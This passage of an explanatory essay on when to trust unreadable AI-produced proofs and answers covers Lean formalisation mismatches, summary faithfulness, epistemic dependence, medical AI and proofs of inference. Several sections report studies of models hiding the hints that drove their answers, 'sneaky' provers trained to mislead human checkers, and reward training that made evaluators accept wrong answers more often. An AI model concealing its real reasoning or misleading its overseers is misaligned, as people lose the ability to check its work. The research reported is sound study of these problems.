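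The presumption of independence can also be badly wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but the presumption predicts infinitely many. There are about N³ ways to choose three numbers up to N, and the difference between the two sides can be as large as about N³. If the differences behaved like random numbers, there should be a few new solutions each time N doubles. ARC would say that the argument left out a connection, but nobody can tell from the estimate alone how much it left out.

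This lets someone who wants a network to look safe cheat by mentioning only the connections that lower the estimate of danger. ARC therefore wants an estimation method that nobody can push in a predictable direction by choosing what to mention. Christiano and colleagues proposed conditions for such a method in 2024, but there still seems to be no practical method that meets them for networks in general.

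A further difficulty is that a network's behaviour depends on the world as well as on its learned numbers. A language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" does well because people write that Paris is the capital of France. Reasoning about the model's internal workings cannot show that they do. David Matolcsi discussed obstacles to finding explanations in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025).

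The approach also assumes that striking behaviour has an explanation. In 2025 Neyman presented a precise version of this assumption. For example, a circuit might turn 30 bits into 30 bits and never give two inputs the same output. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit of this kind, each of those inputs has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 should do so. If none does, it is hard to believe that this is an accident. ARC conjectures that, for circuits of any size, every circuit with this property has a short piece of advice that helps a fast program recognise it, and that the program would accept at most 1 per cent of random circuits. This is a weaker requirement than a proof, since the program may sometimes be wrong, but nobody knows whether it can always be met.

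Experiments have been modest so far. Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small language models produce particular rare words. One method fitted a probability distribution to the models' internal signals and extended it to cases too rare to observe. It did better than random testing, but worse than a method that searched for inputs that lead to the rare word. In 2025 ARC set a goal of matching the accuracy of random testing, with the same amount of computing, by reasoning from a network's structure.

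In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny neural networks for others to try to explain. One has only 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten, with about 95 per cent accuracy. ARC offered this network as a challenge because its own researchers could explain only part of how the network works.

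## What a summary of an unreadable proof is worth

Most people who want to know how an unreadable proof works will read a summary of it, often one that an AI system wrote. They have reason to trust the summary only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches the proof. They may be inclined to trust it because a checker has accepted the proof, but that doesn't show that the summary is faithful. To find that out, somebody has to compare the two, which may require the audit that nobody could carry out.

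The problem hardly arises for a summary that only states the result, such as "every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2", because a mathematician can compare it with the short formal statement in Mathlib. If the two match, the checkers' acceptance of Alpöge's 17 million lines also justifies the summary.

A summary that outlines the proof is much harder to check. Suppose it describes the proof as bounding swings in a count of the primes. The checkers' verdict gives no reason to believe this description, because the theorem would still be true if the proof did something else.

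Some summaries persuade without giving evidence, because they would sound equally convincing if the proof were wrong. Terence Tao told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that weak mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly and stressing the wrong things, but "AI has broken that signal." Suppose half of an AI system's proofs are valid, and it can write a convincing summary for 95 per cent of the valid ones and 90 per cent of the invalid ones. A convincing summary should then raise a reader's confidence in the proof from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent.

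### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

In September 2026, OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof of the same theorem, and many people took the Lean proof as evidence that the written one was correct.

The theorem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that such a flow can. In the company's example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex spirals inward, becoming longer, thinner and faster, while its energy stays finite. The result settles one of the official versions of the problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, though OpenAI said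 it didn't intend to claim the prize.

A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started work. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that formalising the 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours. He used an old rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and assumed that a research paper takes 20 times as much effort. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even without it the job would have taken one person more than three years.

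Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians had learned very little from the paper, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to gain any understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. Specialists can audit a 166-page proof, but they had barely begun, and most already believed the result. Gómez-Serrano said the Lean code had compiled as expected, so the community seemed to agree that "it is correct".

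"It" could mean the theorem or the paper. The Lean proof is very good evidence for the theorem if the theorem's formal statement is the intended one. Whether the proof is also evidence for the paper depends on whether the two contain the same argument.

Mathematicians may face this question often, because Lean now lets people claim a theorem before they have written it up properly. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) compares this use of Lean to a time-stamp. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had been working on equations related to Navier-Stokes. Buckmaster called their own AI-written proof "the most horrendous" he had seen (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*), but they verified it in Lean anyway and planned to rewrite it later.

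### A wrong proof that becomes a correct one

On 6 October, the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argued in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof isn't a faithful translation of the paper it is meant to formalise, so it doesn't guarantee that the paper is right. They don't claim that the paper contains a mistake.

An AI system that autoformalises a written proof usually writes Lean code with the proof as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. Nothing in this loop tests whether the code still follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

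Bastounis and colleagues show this with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this faulty proof: p has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and neither factor is negative when x is at least −1.

Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is less than 1. The double root is really at 1, so the correct factorisation is

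p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

The square can't be negative, and x + 1 can't be negative when x is at least −1, so the theorem is true. When Bastounis and colleagues asked for the faulty argument as a Lean proof that compiles, the chatbot found the correct roots and returned a valid proof. Such a proof could look like this:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
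  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The `have` line states the correct factorisation, and `ring` confirms it by multiplying out the brackets. `ring` would have failed with the faulty factorisation. The last line combines the facts that a square is never negative and that x + 1 isn't negative here. A student who handed in the faulty proof along with this code could truthfully say that Lean had verified her theorem, but her own argument would still be wrong.

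A correct proof can also change in translation. In another example, the theorem is about a symmetric matrix, a square table of numbers that stays the same when you reflect it in its diagonal. If you multiply the matrix by itself, the numbers on the diagonal of the result add up to zero or more. The written proof first changes the coordinates to make every number off the diagonal 0. The chatbot's Lean proof skipped this step and showed directly that the total is the sum of the squares of all the entries in the original matrix. Both arguments are valid, and the Lean version is arguably better, but a reader can't tell from it whether the change of coordinates was sound.

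### Four derivatives or five

OpenAI's Lean code differs from the paper in a similar way. One lemma in the paper concerns the equation

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F,

where F is a known smooth function that repeats in both directions, like a wallpaper pattern, and φ is the solution. According to the paper, a limit on F and its first m + 4 derivatives also limits φ and its first m derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs a limit on m + 5 derivatives of F.

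We can see where the numbers come from by writing F as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency k = (k₁, k₂), a pair of whole numbers, and |k| is the size of the frequency.

1. If F has m + 4 limited derivatives, the wave with frequency k can't be larger than about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
2. To solve the equation, we divide each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This can be close to zero: for k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03. But it is never smaller in size than a constant divided by |k|, so the division makes a wave at most about |k| times larger.
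3. Taking m derivatives makes the wave at most about |k|ᵐ times larger.

Altogether, each wave in the answer is at most about

|k|ᵐ × |k| / |k|ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/|k|³.

There are 8r frequencies whose larger entry has size r, so together they contribute about 8r/r³ = 8/r². The sum over all r is finite. If we had started with m + 3 derivatives, the contributions would have been about 8/r, and their sum would be infinite, so this method needs at least four extra derivatives. The Lean proof uses a cruder general lemma that requires a fifth.

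For the main theorem, the difference seems harmless. The functions are smooth, so they have a fifth derivative, and Lean accepted the whole proof with the weaker version. But suppose another mathematician has a function with only four limited derivatives and cites OpenAI's lemma because "the paper is verified in Lean". Lean hasn't verified the lemma for her case, so she would have to check the written argument herself.

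The paper and the Lean version also differ in how they bound the effect of pressure far from the centre. The paper's bound depends on the size of a certain velocity, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that velocity varies. The Lean proof of the bound is different too, and does not use a published theorem that the written proof cites.

Bastounis and colleagues worked through only these two examples in detail, so they haven't shown how much of the paper differs from the code. Based on preliminary checks, they also expect substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations. OpenAI described the code as formalising "the results presented in" the two papers. That is a weaker claim than saying the code translates them line by line, but a reader could easily take the lemmas to be among those results.

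Even with the Lean proof translated back into English, someone would have to confirm that the English matched the Lean proof and contained the same argument as the paper. But the translation would at least be an attempt to describe a proof that is known to be valid.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

The halting problem is to decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Bastounis and colleagues claim that faithful translation into Lean is even harder.

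They imagine a textbook whose author writes down a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients. He defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. Then he sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but r means something only if n exists. No such n exists for the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, because the equation always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0. Lean can still accept a translation of the passage, because Mathlib's junk value for the smallest number in an empty set is 0. Then r is 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation and argue that a faithful translator would have refused.

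To know when to refuse, the translator would have to find out whether n exists. For every computer program, there is a polynomial in n and nine unknowns whose equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. The number in the textbook therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

Even a machine that could solve the halting problem would struggle to tell whether a program stops on every input. It could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found one on which the program runs forever, but if the program stopped on every input, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method always works either. They get harder and harder questions, without any upper limit, by complicating the definition of n.

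This rules out a translator that always either gives a faithful translation or correctly reports that there is none, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know". Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would have to give that answer sometimes. The result also doesn't show how often this would happen with ordinary mathematics. Programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop, although no method solves the halting problem for every program.

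The argument also depends on a strict idea of faithfulness. A person could translate the textbook passage into French without knowing whether n exists, and the French version would have the same gap. A Lean translator could do much the same by defining n only under the explicit assumption that such a number exists. If the author had claimed that it does, the translator could state that claim as a separate lemma and mark its missing proof with `sorry`, so that readers would see what the author had left unproved.

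Nothing this deep explains the mismatch between four derivatives and five. It more likely arose because OpenAI's system needed only a proof that Lean would accept. Anyone can see the mismatch by placing the two bounds side by side. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a mismatch in the lemma, it found this one in less than four minutes. A leading question like that invites false alarms, but they checked the answer by hand. There doesn't seem to be a published reply to their paper yet.

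But AI systems can't yet be relied on to find such problems. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 definitions and theorems. Other AI systems had done most of the work of checking that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who looked at a book in which Meta reported formalising 56 per cent of the target statements. He couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. This is one user's verdict on one book, but it concerns misstated theorems, which are usually easier to spot than a changed argument.

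### How well language models summarise checked proofs

*ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can explain a proof already known to be correct. Automated reasoning programs produced 150 proofs, 50 each about cells, recipes and drones in flight. Nine models had to pick up to three key steps from each proof, summarise the reasoning, and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a drone pilot. Two graduate students did the same tasks without AI.

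In one of the drone proofs, a damaged rotor and poor balance together lead to a warning of drone damage, then to a general warning, and then to "warning level 5". The human-written message was "Warning! Propeller p1 has detached and drone d is unbalanced!" A small model instead wrote that the drone had been flagged because of "warningofdronedamage(d)". That is true, but the pilot still wouldn't know what was wrong.

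The models made this kind of choice consistently. Jobanputra and colleagues measured how far back in the proof each key step lay, from 0 for the conclusion to 1 for the starting facts. The students' choices averaged about 0.4 and spanned almost the whole range, while most models stayed close to the conclusion. The gap between students and models was widest for the drones, where the cause of a warning often lies near the start of the proof.

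Five people then rated the texts. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| Writer | Faithfulness of summary | Coverage of key steps | Readability | Faithfulness of short message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.35 | 4.96 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.00 | 4.60 | 3.57 | 4.24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.00 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 4.44 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 3.86 | 4.63 | 3.83 | 4.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.76 | 3.65 | 4.05 | 3.67 |

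Of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the most readable summaries and the least faithful ones. It also did very well on automatic scores, which measure how closely a text resembles a human one. Its typical error was to call two things "equivalent" when the proof showed only that one was a kind of the other, like turning "every spaniel is a dog" into "spaniels and dogs are the same". A reader who judged these summaries by their style or automatic scores would have trusted the least faithful model.

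Giving a model the whole proof didn't always help. In a follow-up experiment, Jobanputra and colleagues gave two models either the full proof or only its starting facts and rules. For drones, experts preferred the message based on the full proof in 82.5 per cent of comparisons. For cells, they preferred it in only 17.5 per cent and favoured the other message in 45 per cent. The models tended to use general terms from late in the proof, such as "cancer models", when the starting facts named a particular cancer.

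These models are small or old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But the raters could compare each summary with its proof because the proofs had at most about 100 steps, and nobody can do that with 17 million lines.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this text as an explanation of why the system gave its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning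 that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity didn't explain the omissions.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13 per cent of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in well under 1 per cent for the best reasoning models. They also found that models working on hard competition problems sometimes made an unjustified leap and presented the result as a rigorous proof.

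Written reasoning reveals more when a model can't solve the task without writing down its steps, because the text then has to contain much of the work. A model can follow a hint such as "the professor thinks it's A" without any working. In December 2025 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a monitor could infer most but not all of the behaviour they tested from the written reasoning of most leading models, and that longer reasoning generally made this easier.

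A mathematical proof is no weaker if the model gave a false account of how it found the proof. Unfaithful reasoning is more serious when the model's reasoning is the only justification for an answer, as with much medical or legal advice. If the model doesn't disclose that a hint determined its answer, the reader can't judge whether the hint was reliable.

### Explanations that raise trust in wrong answers

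People tend to rely more on an answer when it comes with an explanation, even when the answer is wrong. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found this in an experiment where 308 people answered questions with help from a language model. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

In an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, people checked factual claims. ChatGPT's explanations helped when they were right, but when the explanations were wrong, people judged the claims correctly only about a third of the time, which was worse than with no help.

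Training can make this problem worse. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) rewarded language models for answers that evaluators approved of. The models did not get better at the tasks, but human evaluators working under a time limit accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming tasks.

But explanations don't always have this effect. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people relied less on its wrong answers when it highlighted its suggested path, because they could follow the path and see that it ran into a wall. Such an explanation works like a certificate, since it makes the answer easier to check. An outline of an unreadable proof lacks this advantage if the reader has no practical way to test it.

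### Training models to write solutions people can check

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make solutions easier to check in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then learned from the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

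The sneaky role keeps the verifier from accepting anything that merely looks right. As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful solutions, though they had no part in the training. They also became worse at spotting mistakes in the sneaky ones, so the same process had produced a model that was good at misleading them.

Training for legibility also limited accuracy, achieving only about half the gain that came from training a model only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a "legibility tax".

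*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, even if its solution is unreadable, and the other learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. The solver keeps its accuracy, but the rewritten solution is a kind of summary and can be unfaithful to the original. This need not matter if the rewritten solution is complete and a reader can check it, because it then justifies the answer by itself. But legible steps alone wouldn't make it feasible to audit a proof that would fill thousands of pages however well it was written.

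### Summaries linked to checked lemmas

A more modest way to make an outline trustworthy is to link every line to a lemma that a checker has accepted. Many Lean projects already have a "blueprint", a readable plan in which each statement links to its formal counterpart and a diagram shows which results depend on which. Someone who doubts a line can follow its link and compare the line with a single formal statement.

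The links give good reason to believe each lemma as stated in Lean. A program can also confirm that the main theorem depends on the lemma. Without that check, a summary could cite an unused result as a step in the proof, with a working link. Bastounis and colleagues noticed a possible example in OpenAI's code, a pressure bound that the main theorem doesn't appear to use.

A link doesn't guarantee that the sentence matches the lemma. If OpenAI's paper had linked its claim about four derivatives to the Lean theorem about five, the link would have led to a valid theorem that doesn't support the claim. The reader has to notice the mismatch, and may first have to look up several definitions to understand the formal statement.

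Still, she has far less to read than in an audit. If a summary has 300 lines and each comparison takes five minutes, she can check every line in 25 hours. She could also check a random sample of lines, which suits a summary better than a proof because one wrong line does less damage to a summary.

Links can't show whether the summary includes the right lemmas. A model with the tendencies Jobanputra and colleagues found could list 300 results from near the end of a proof, describe each correctly, and leave out the idea that made the proof possible. A reader would notice the omission only if she knew the proof well enough to write a better summary herself.

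## Trust based on where an output came from

A reader who can't check a proof, or a summary of it, may still know who or what produced it. She might trust it because an expert vouches for it, because the process that produced it has usually been right, or because a digital signature shows that it comes from a source she already trusts. People rely on where things come from in these ways whenever they take a pill or board a plane.

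### Taking an expert's word

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it is rational to rely on people whose reasons we can't check, and that we would know very little if we didn't. Suppose Anna has good reason to believe that Ben has good reason to believe a claim. On Hardwig's principle, Anna then has good reason to believe it too, even if she doesn't know Ben's reasons and couldn't follow them if he told her.

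His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how long certain particles last before decaying. The work took far more time than one person has in a career and needed several specialities, so no author could have checked all of it. If people could know only what they had checked themselves, none of the 99 would have known their own result was correct.

Hardwig added in 1991 that Anna has to trust Ben's character as well as his skill. Ben must be honest, competent, careful and aware of the limits of his knowledge. Alpöge met the last condition when he admitted that he hadn't mastered the mathematics around his argument, though the admission also made his word weaker evidence for the theorem.

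These conditions are harder to apply to a language model, because it has no career at risk and can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. A mathematician who vouches for a false theorem may damage her reputation, and colleagues who know her can often tell when she is unsure.

With an AI system, it's also possible that nobody knows the reasons behind an output. Somebody had measured or calculated each number in the physics paper, so anyone who trusted the paper was relying on people who had the evidence. But Maier points out that nobody, including Alpöge, can explain the whole proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Someone who believes the theorem because Andrew Sutherland vouches for it can still use Hardwig's principle, because Sutherland has a good reason to believe it. However, his reason is that several programs accepted the proof, not that he followed it himself. If a chatbot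 gives an answer without a certificate, there may be nobody who has a good reason to believe it.

### A draft with expert backing

Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, written without AI, is a more traditional case. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months when Ravi Vakil posted it a year earlier than planned. Claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis appear every year, but experts give hardly any of them this much attention, so outsiders had reason to take the draft seriously.

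They had much less reason to believe it was correct. Conrad was still reading and had not vouched for the result, and at ten pages a day even one reading would take three months. Then, within hours, readers reported problems they had found with AI models.

Those reports also came from opaque systems, and AI models sometimes object to sound steps. But an objection to a particular step is much easier to check than a whole proof. Masullo and Conrad can look at the step and judge whether the objection is right, regardless of whether it came from a professor or a chatbot. Understanding AI reported the following week that mathematicians were still working through the draft, and it isn't yet clear whether Masullo can repair it.

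The readable draft, written by a human and backed by respected mathematicians, therefore gave people less justification for believing the hypothesis than 17 million lines that nobody had read. The draft may still be more useful for understanding, if enough of it is correct.

### Processes nobody can follow

Long before chatbots, scientists who used computer simulations had to decide whether to trust processes they couldn't follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for her to know all of this.

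In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) interpret the things a person doesn't know as steps of a justification. She may have no access to the steps, as with a bank's secret loan software, or have access but be unable to survey them, as with Alpöge's code. What counts as a step depends on what she already knows. If she understands how a processor adds two numbers, she can treat each addition as a single step, so a short program need not be opaque to her.

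Nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast if they had to survey every step behind it. Durán and Formanek instead adapt Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but if a bad machine made it by luck, there is no reason to expect another.

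Critics of Goldman's theory say that reliability isn't enough to justify a belief. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence of this. When Norman suddenly believes that the president is in New York, he is right, but the belief seems irrational. Durán and Formanek's version of the theory, computational reliabilism, deals with cases like this by requiring a researcher to be able to give reasons for thinking that a simulation is reliable. If she can, she may believe its results without surveying its steps. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such reasons.

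- **Verification and validation.** Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build different models of the same thing and see where they agree. In one example, two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak. One simulation followed individuals and the other followed whole populations, and the latter had 5 to 10 per cent more people affected.
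- **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques that have worked before make a new simulation more credible, although a technique that works in one field may fail in another.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts approve the assumptions and notice when a result falls outside the expected range. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself for most simulations, but more important in climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

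Durán and Formanek's extra requirement leads to a familiar regress, because the evidence that a simulation is reliable must itself come from a reliable source, and so on. They acknowledge that they can't say where this chain ends. They also don't measure how much each source contributes, so a doctor can't use their account to judge whether the evidence for a particular system is strong enough. Burge would let people rely on a transparent computer without any evidence of its reliability, but he wouldn't let them rely on an opaque language model in the same way.

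Robustness is also easy to overestimate with language models. Three chatbots trained on much of the same text may agree because they repeat the same mistake. Even the two epidemic simulations used the same starting conditions, so their agreement couldn't reveal a mistake in those conditions.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed another objection to reliabilism in 1998, the generality problem. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dose of medicine for a child. The process that produced the answer can be described as "this chatbot", "this chatbot answering medical questions" or "this chatbot recommending doses for children", and each may have a different track record. A broad description may include too many irrelevant successes, while a very narrow one may include only the answer in question. Reliabilism doesn't determine which description to use, so anyone who tests an AI system has to choose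 one.

### What 300 correct answers show

Suppose a hospital draws 300 questions at random from its records, and an AI system answers them all correctly. If the system's error rate were 1 per cent or more, the probability of no mistakes would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. The hospital can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The same calculation applies to a random sample of 300 lines from a proof. In general, if all n answers are correct, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

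| Correct answers in a row | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or 1 in a million |

A single mistake among 300 answers raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The confidence level describes the test, not the particular system that passed it. A system with an error rate of 1 per cent has nearly a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If a company tests 20 such systems independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will pass. If it publishes only the successful test, customers will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

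The limit also applies only to cases like those the hospital tested. If every question was about an adult, the result gives no limit for children. Even a random sample can miss a rare group. Suppose the system is always wrong about patients with a condition that affects 1 in 500. A random sample of 300 patients has a 55 per cent chance of including none of them. The hospital's conclusion may still be true overall, because these mistakes add only 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, but the limit doesn't hold for patients with the condition.

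A track record is especially weak evidence that a long proof is correct. If Claude wrote only one wrong line in a million, we would expect about 17 wrong lines in Alpöge's 17,374,215-line proof. For a 95 per cent chance that every line was right, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 340 million. To establish that rate with 95 per cent confidence, people would have to check about a billion similar lines without finding a mistake, which is much harder than running a kernel on this proof.

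### Accuracy or explanation in medicine

Most medical decisions can't be formally proved correct, so doctors have to choose between other kinds of evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by the philosopher Alex John London, argues that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium helps people with bipolar disorder although nobody is sure why. London therefore sees no reason to reject an accurate AI system just because doctors can't explain its decisions. He wants developers to show that a system is accurate for a specific task, and doctors to use it only for that task.

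He also warned that medical explanations are often wrong. For example, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats can lead to sudden death. In a trial reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The explanation had sounded convincing, but the trial was much stronger evidence about whether to use the drugs.

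People who want explanations can point to a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several systems to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. One system produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have put them in great danger. The most accurate system was a neural network, and the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody had noticed.

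London's rule covers this case in principle, because the researchers had tested how well the network predicted deaths under existing care, not what would happen if hospitals changed that care. But people may not realise that the new task differs from the tested one until they see an explanation. Caruana and colleagues also built a readable model that predicted about as well as the best opaque ones. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this is common when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure, so hospitals may not have to choose between accuracy and explanation.

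Other replies concern what happens after the system gives its answer. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) considered a doctor who disagrees with an accurate but opaque system. She can ask a human colleague what he noticed, and one of them may change their mind, but she can only defer to the system or overrule it. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch (2021) added that a doctor who can't explain a recommendation can't help the patient weigh it against his priorities. These are good reasons to want explanations, but they don't show that a patient lacks justification for believing an accurate diagnosis.

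Ramón Alvarado (2022) compared medical AI with pigeons. In a 2015 experiment, Richard Levenson and colleagues trained pigeons to tell malignant from benign breast tissue in pictures, and the pooled answers of four birds were 99 per cent correct. Most patients would still hesitate to accept a diagnosis from pigeons. The birds did badly at classifying suspicious masses in mammograms, because they memorised the training pictures and couldn't judge new ones.

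London could rightly point out that a test revealed this failure without anyone explaining what went on in the pigeons' heads, but the researchers first had to think of testing the birds on masses. The strongest case for explanations in medicine may be that they suggest which tests to run, as the rule about asthma did.

### Proving which system produced an output

A system's good track record helps justify trust in an output only if the output came from that system. A company might advertise a large model but answer some requests with a cheaper one without telling users, or someone could alter an answer on its way to the user.

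A digital signature can show that a text hasn't changed since it was signed. The company's software computes a short fingerprint of the text and combines it with a secret key to make the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the text, and the check fails if even a comma has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the text, but not which model wrote it.

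Signed software can also be harmful. In 2020 investigators found that attackers had broken into the systems that the company SolarWinds used to build its software. The attackers replaced a source file during the build, and SolarWinds then signed and distributed the result, which as many as 18,000 customers downloaded.

Reproducible builds help against this kind of attack. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets exactly the same file. Independent builders would have got a different file from the one SolarWinds distributed, but the source code wasn't public. Alpöge's code was public, and people who built it compared their results. Maier mentions that one module compiled slightly differently each time without changing the proof. Someone has to find out whether small differences like this are harmless.

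Language model outputs are harder to reproduce. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times, with its random choices switched off, and got 80 different answers. The server groups requests differently depending on how busy it is, which changes the order of some additions and therefore the rounding. The team rewrote the arithmetic routines and got 1,000 identical answers, but in a speed test the improved version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

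Outsiders can repeat a run only if they have the model, which companies often keep secret. A proof of inference avoids this by using zero-knowledge methods. It works roughly like this:

1. The company publishes a fingerprint of the numbers that the model has learned.
2. A user sends a question, and the company returns the answer with a proof.
3. The user's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the question and the answer. It accepts only if the model with that fingerprint really computes that answer, apart from a tiny soundness error.

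The user never sees the model, but producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported taking almost 15 minutes to produce proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of about 1,500 words. The proofs were smaller than 200 kilobytes and took only seconds to check. In 2025 another team needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, but that model dates from 2019 and is about 100 times smaller. The computation required has probably fallen since then, but the largest open models have around a trillion parameters.

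A method that takes less computation is to have the processor certify which model it is running. The chip contains a secret key and uses it to sign a report on its software. In a 2024 test on Nvidia processors, this method slowed typical requests by less than 7 per cent. The user has to trust the manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers with such access extracted secret keys from Intel's version of the technology using equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars.

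None of these methods shows that an answer is true. If a model claims that 8,051 is prime, a perfect proof of inference shows only that this model made the claim. An unsigned note with "83 × 97" on it is much better evidence about the number, because anyone can multiply the factors and see that the claim is false.

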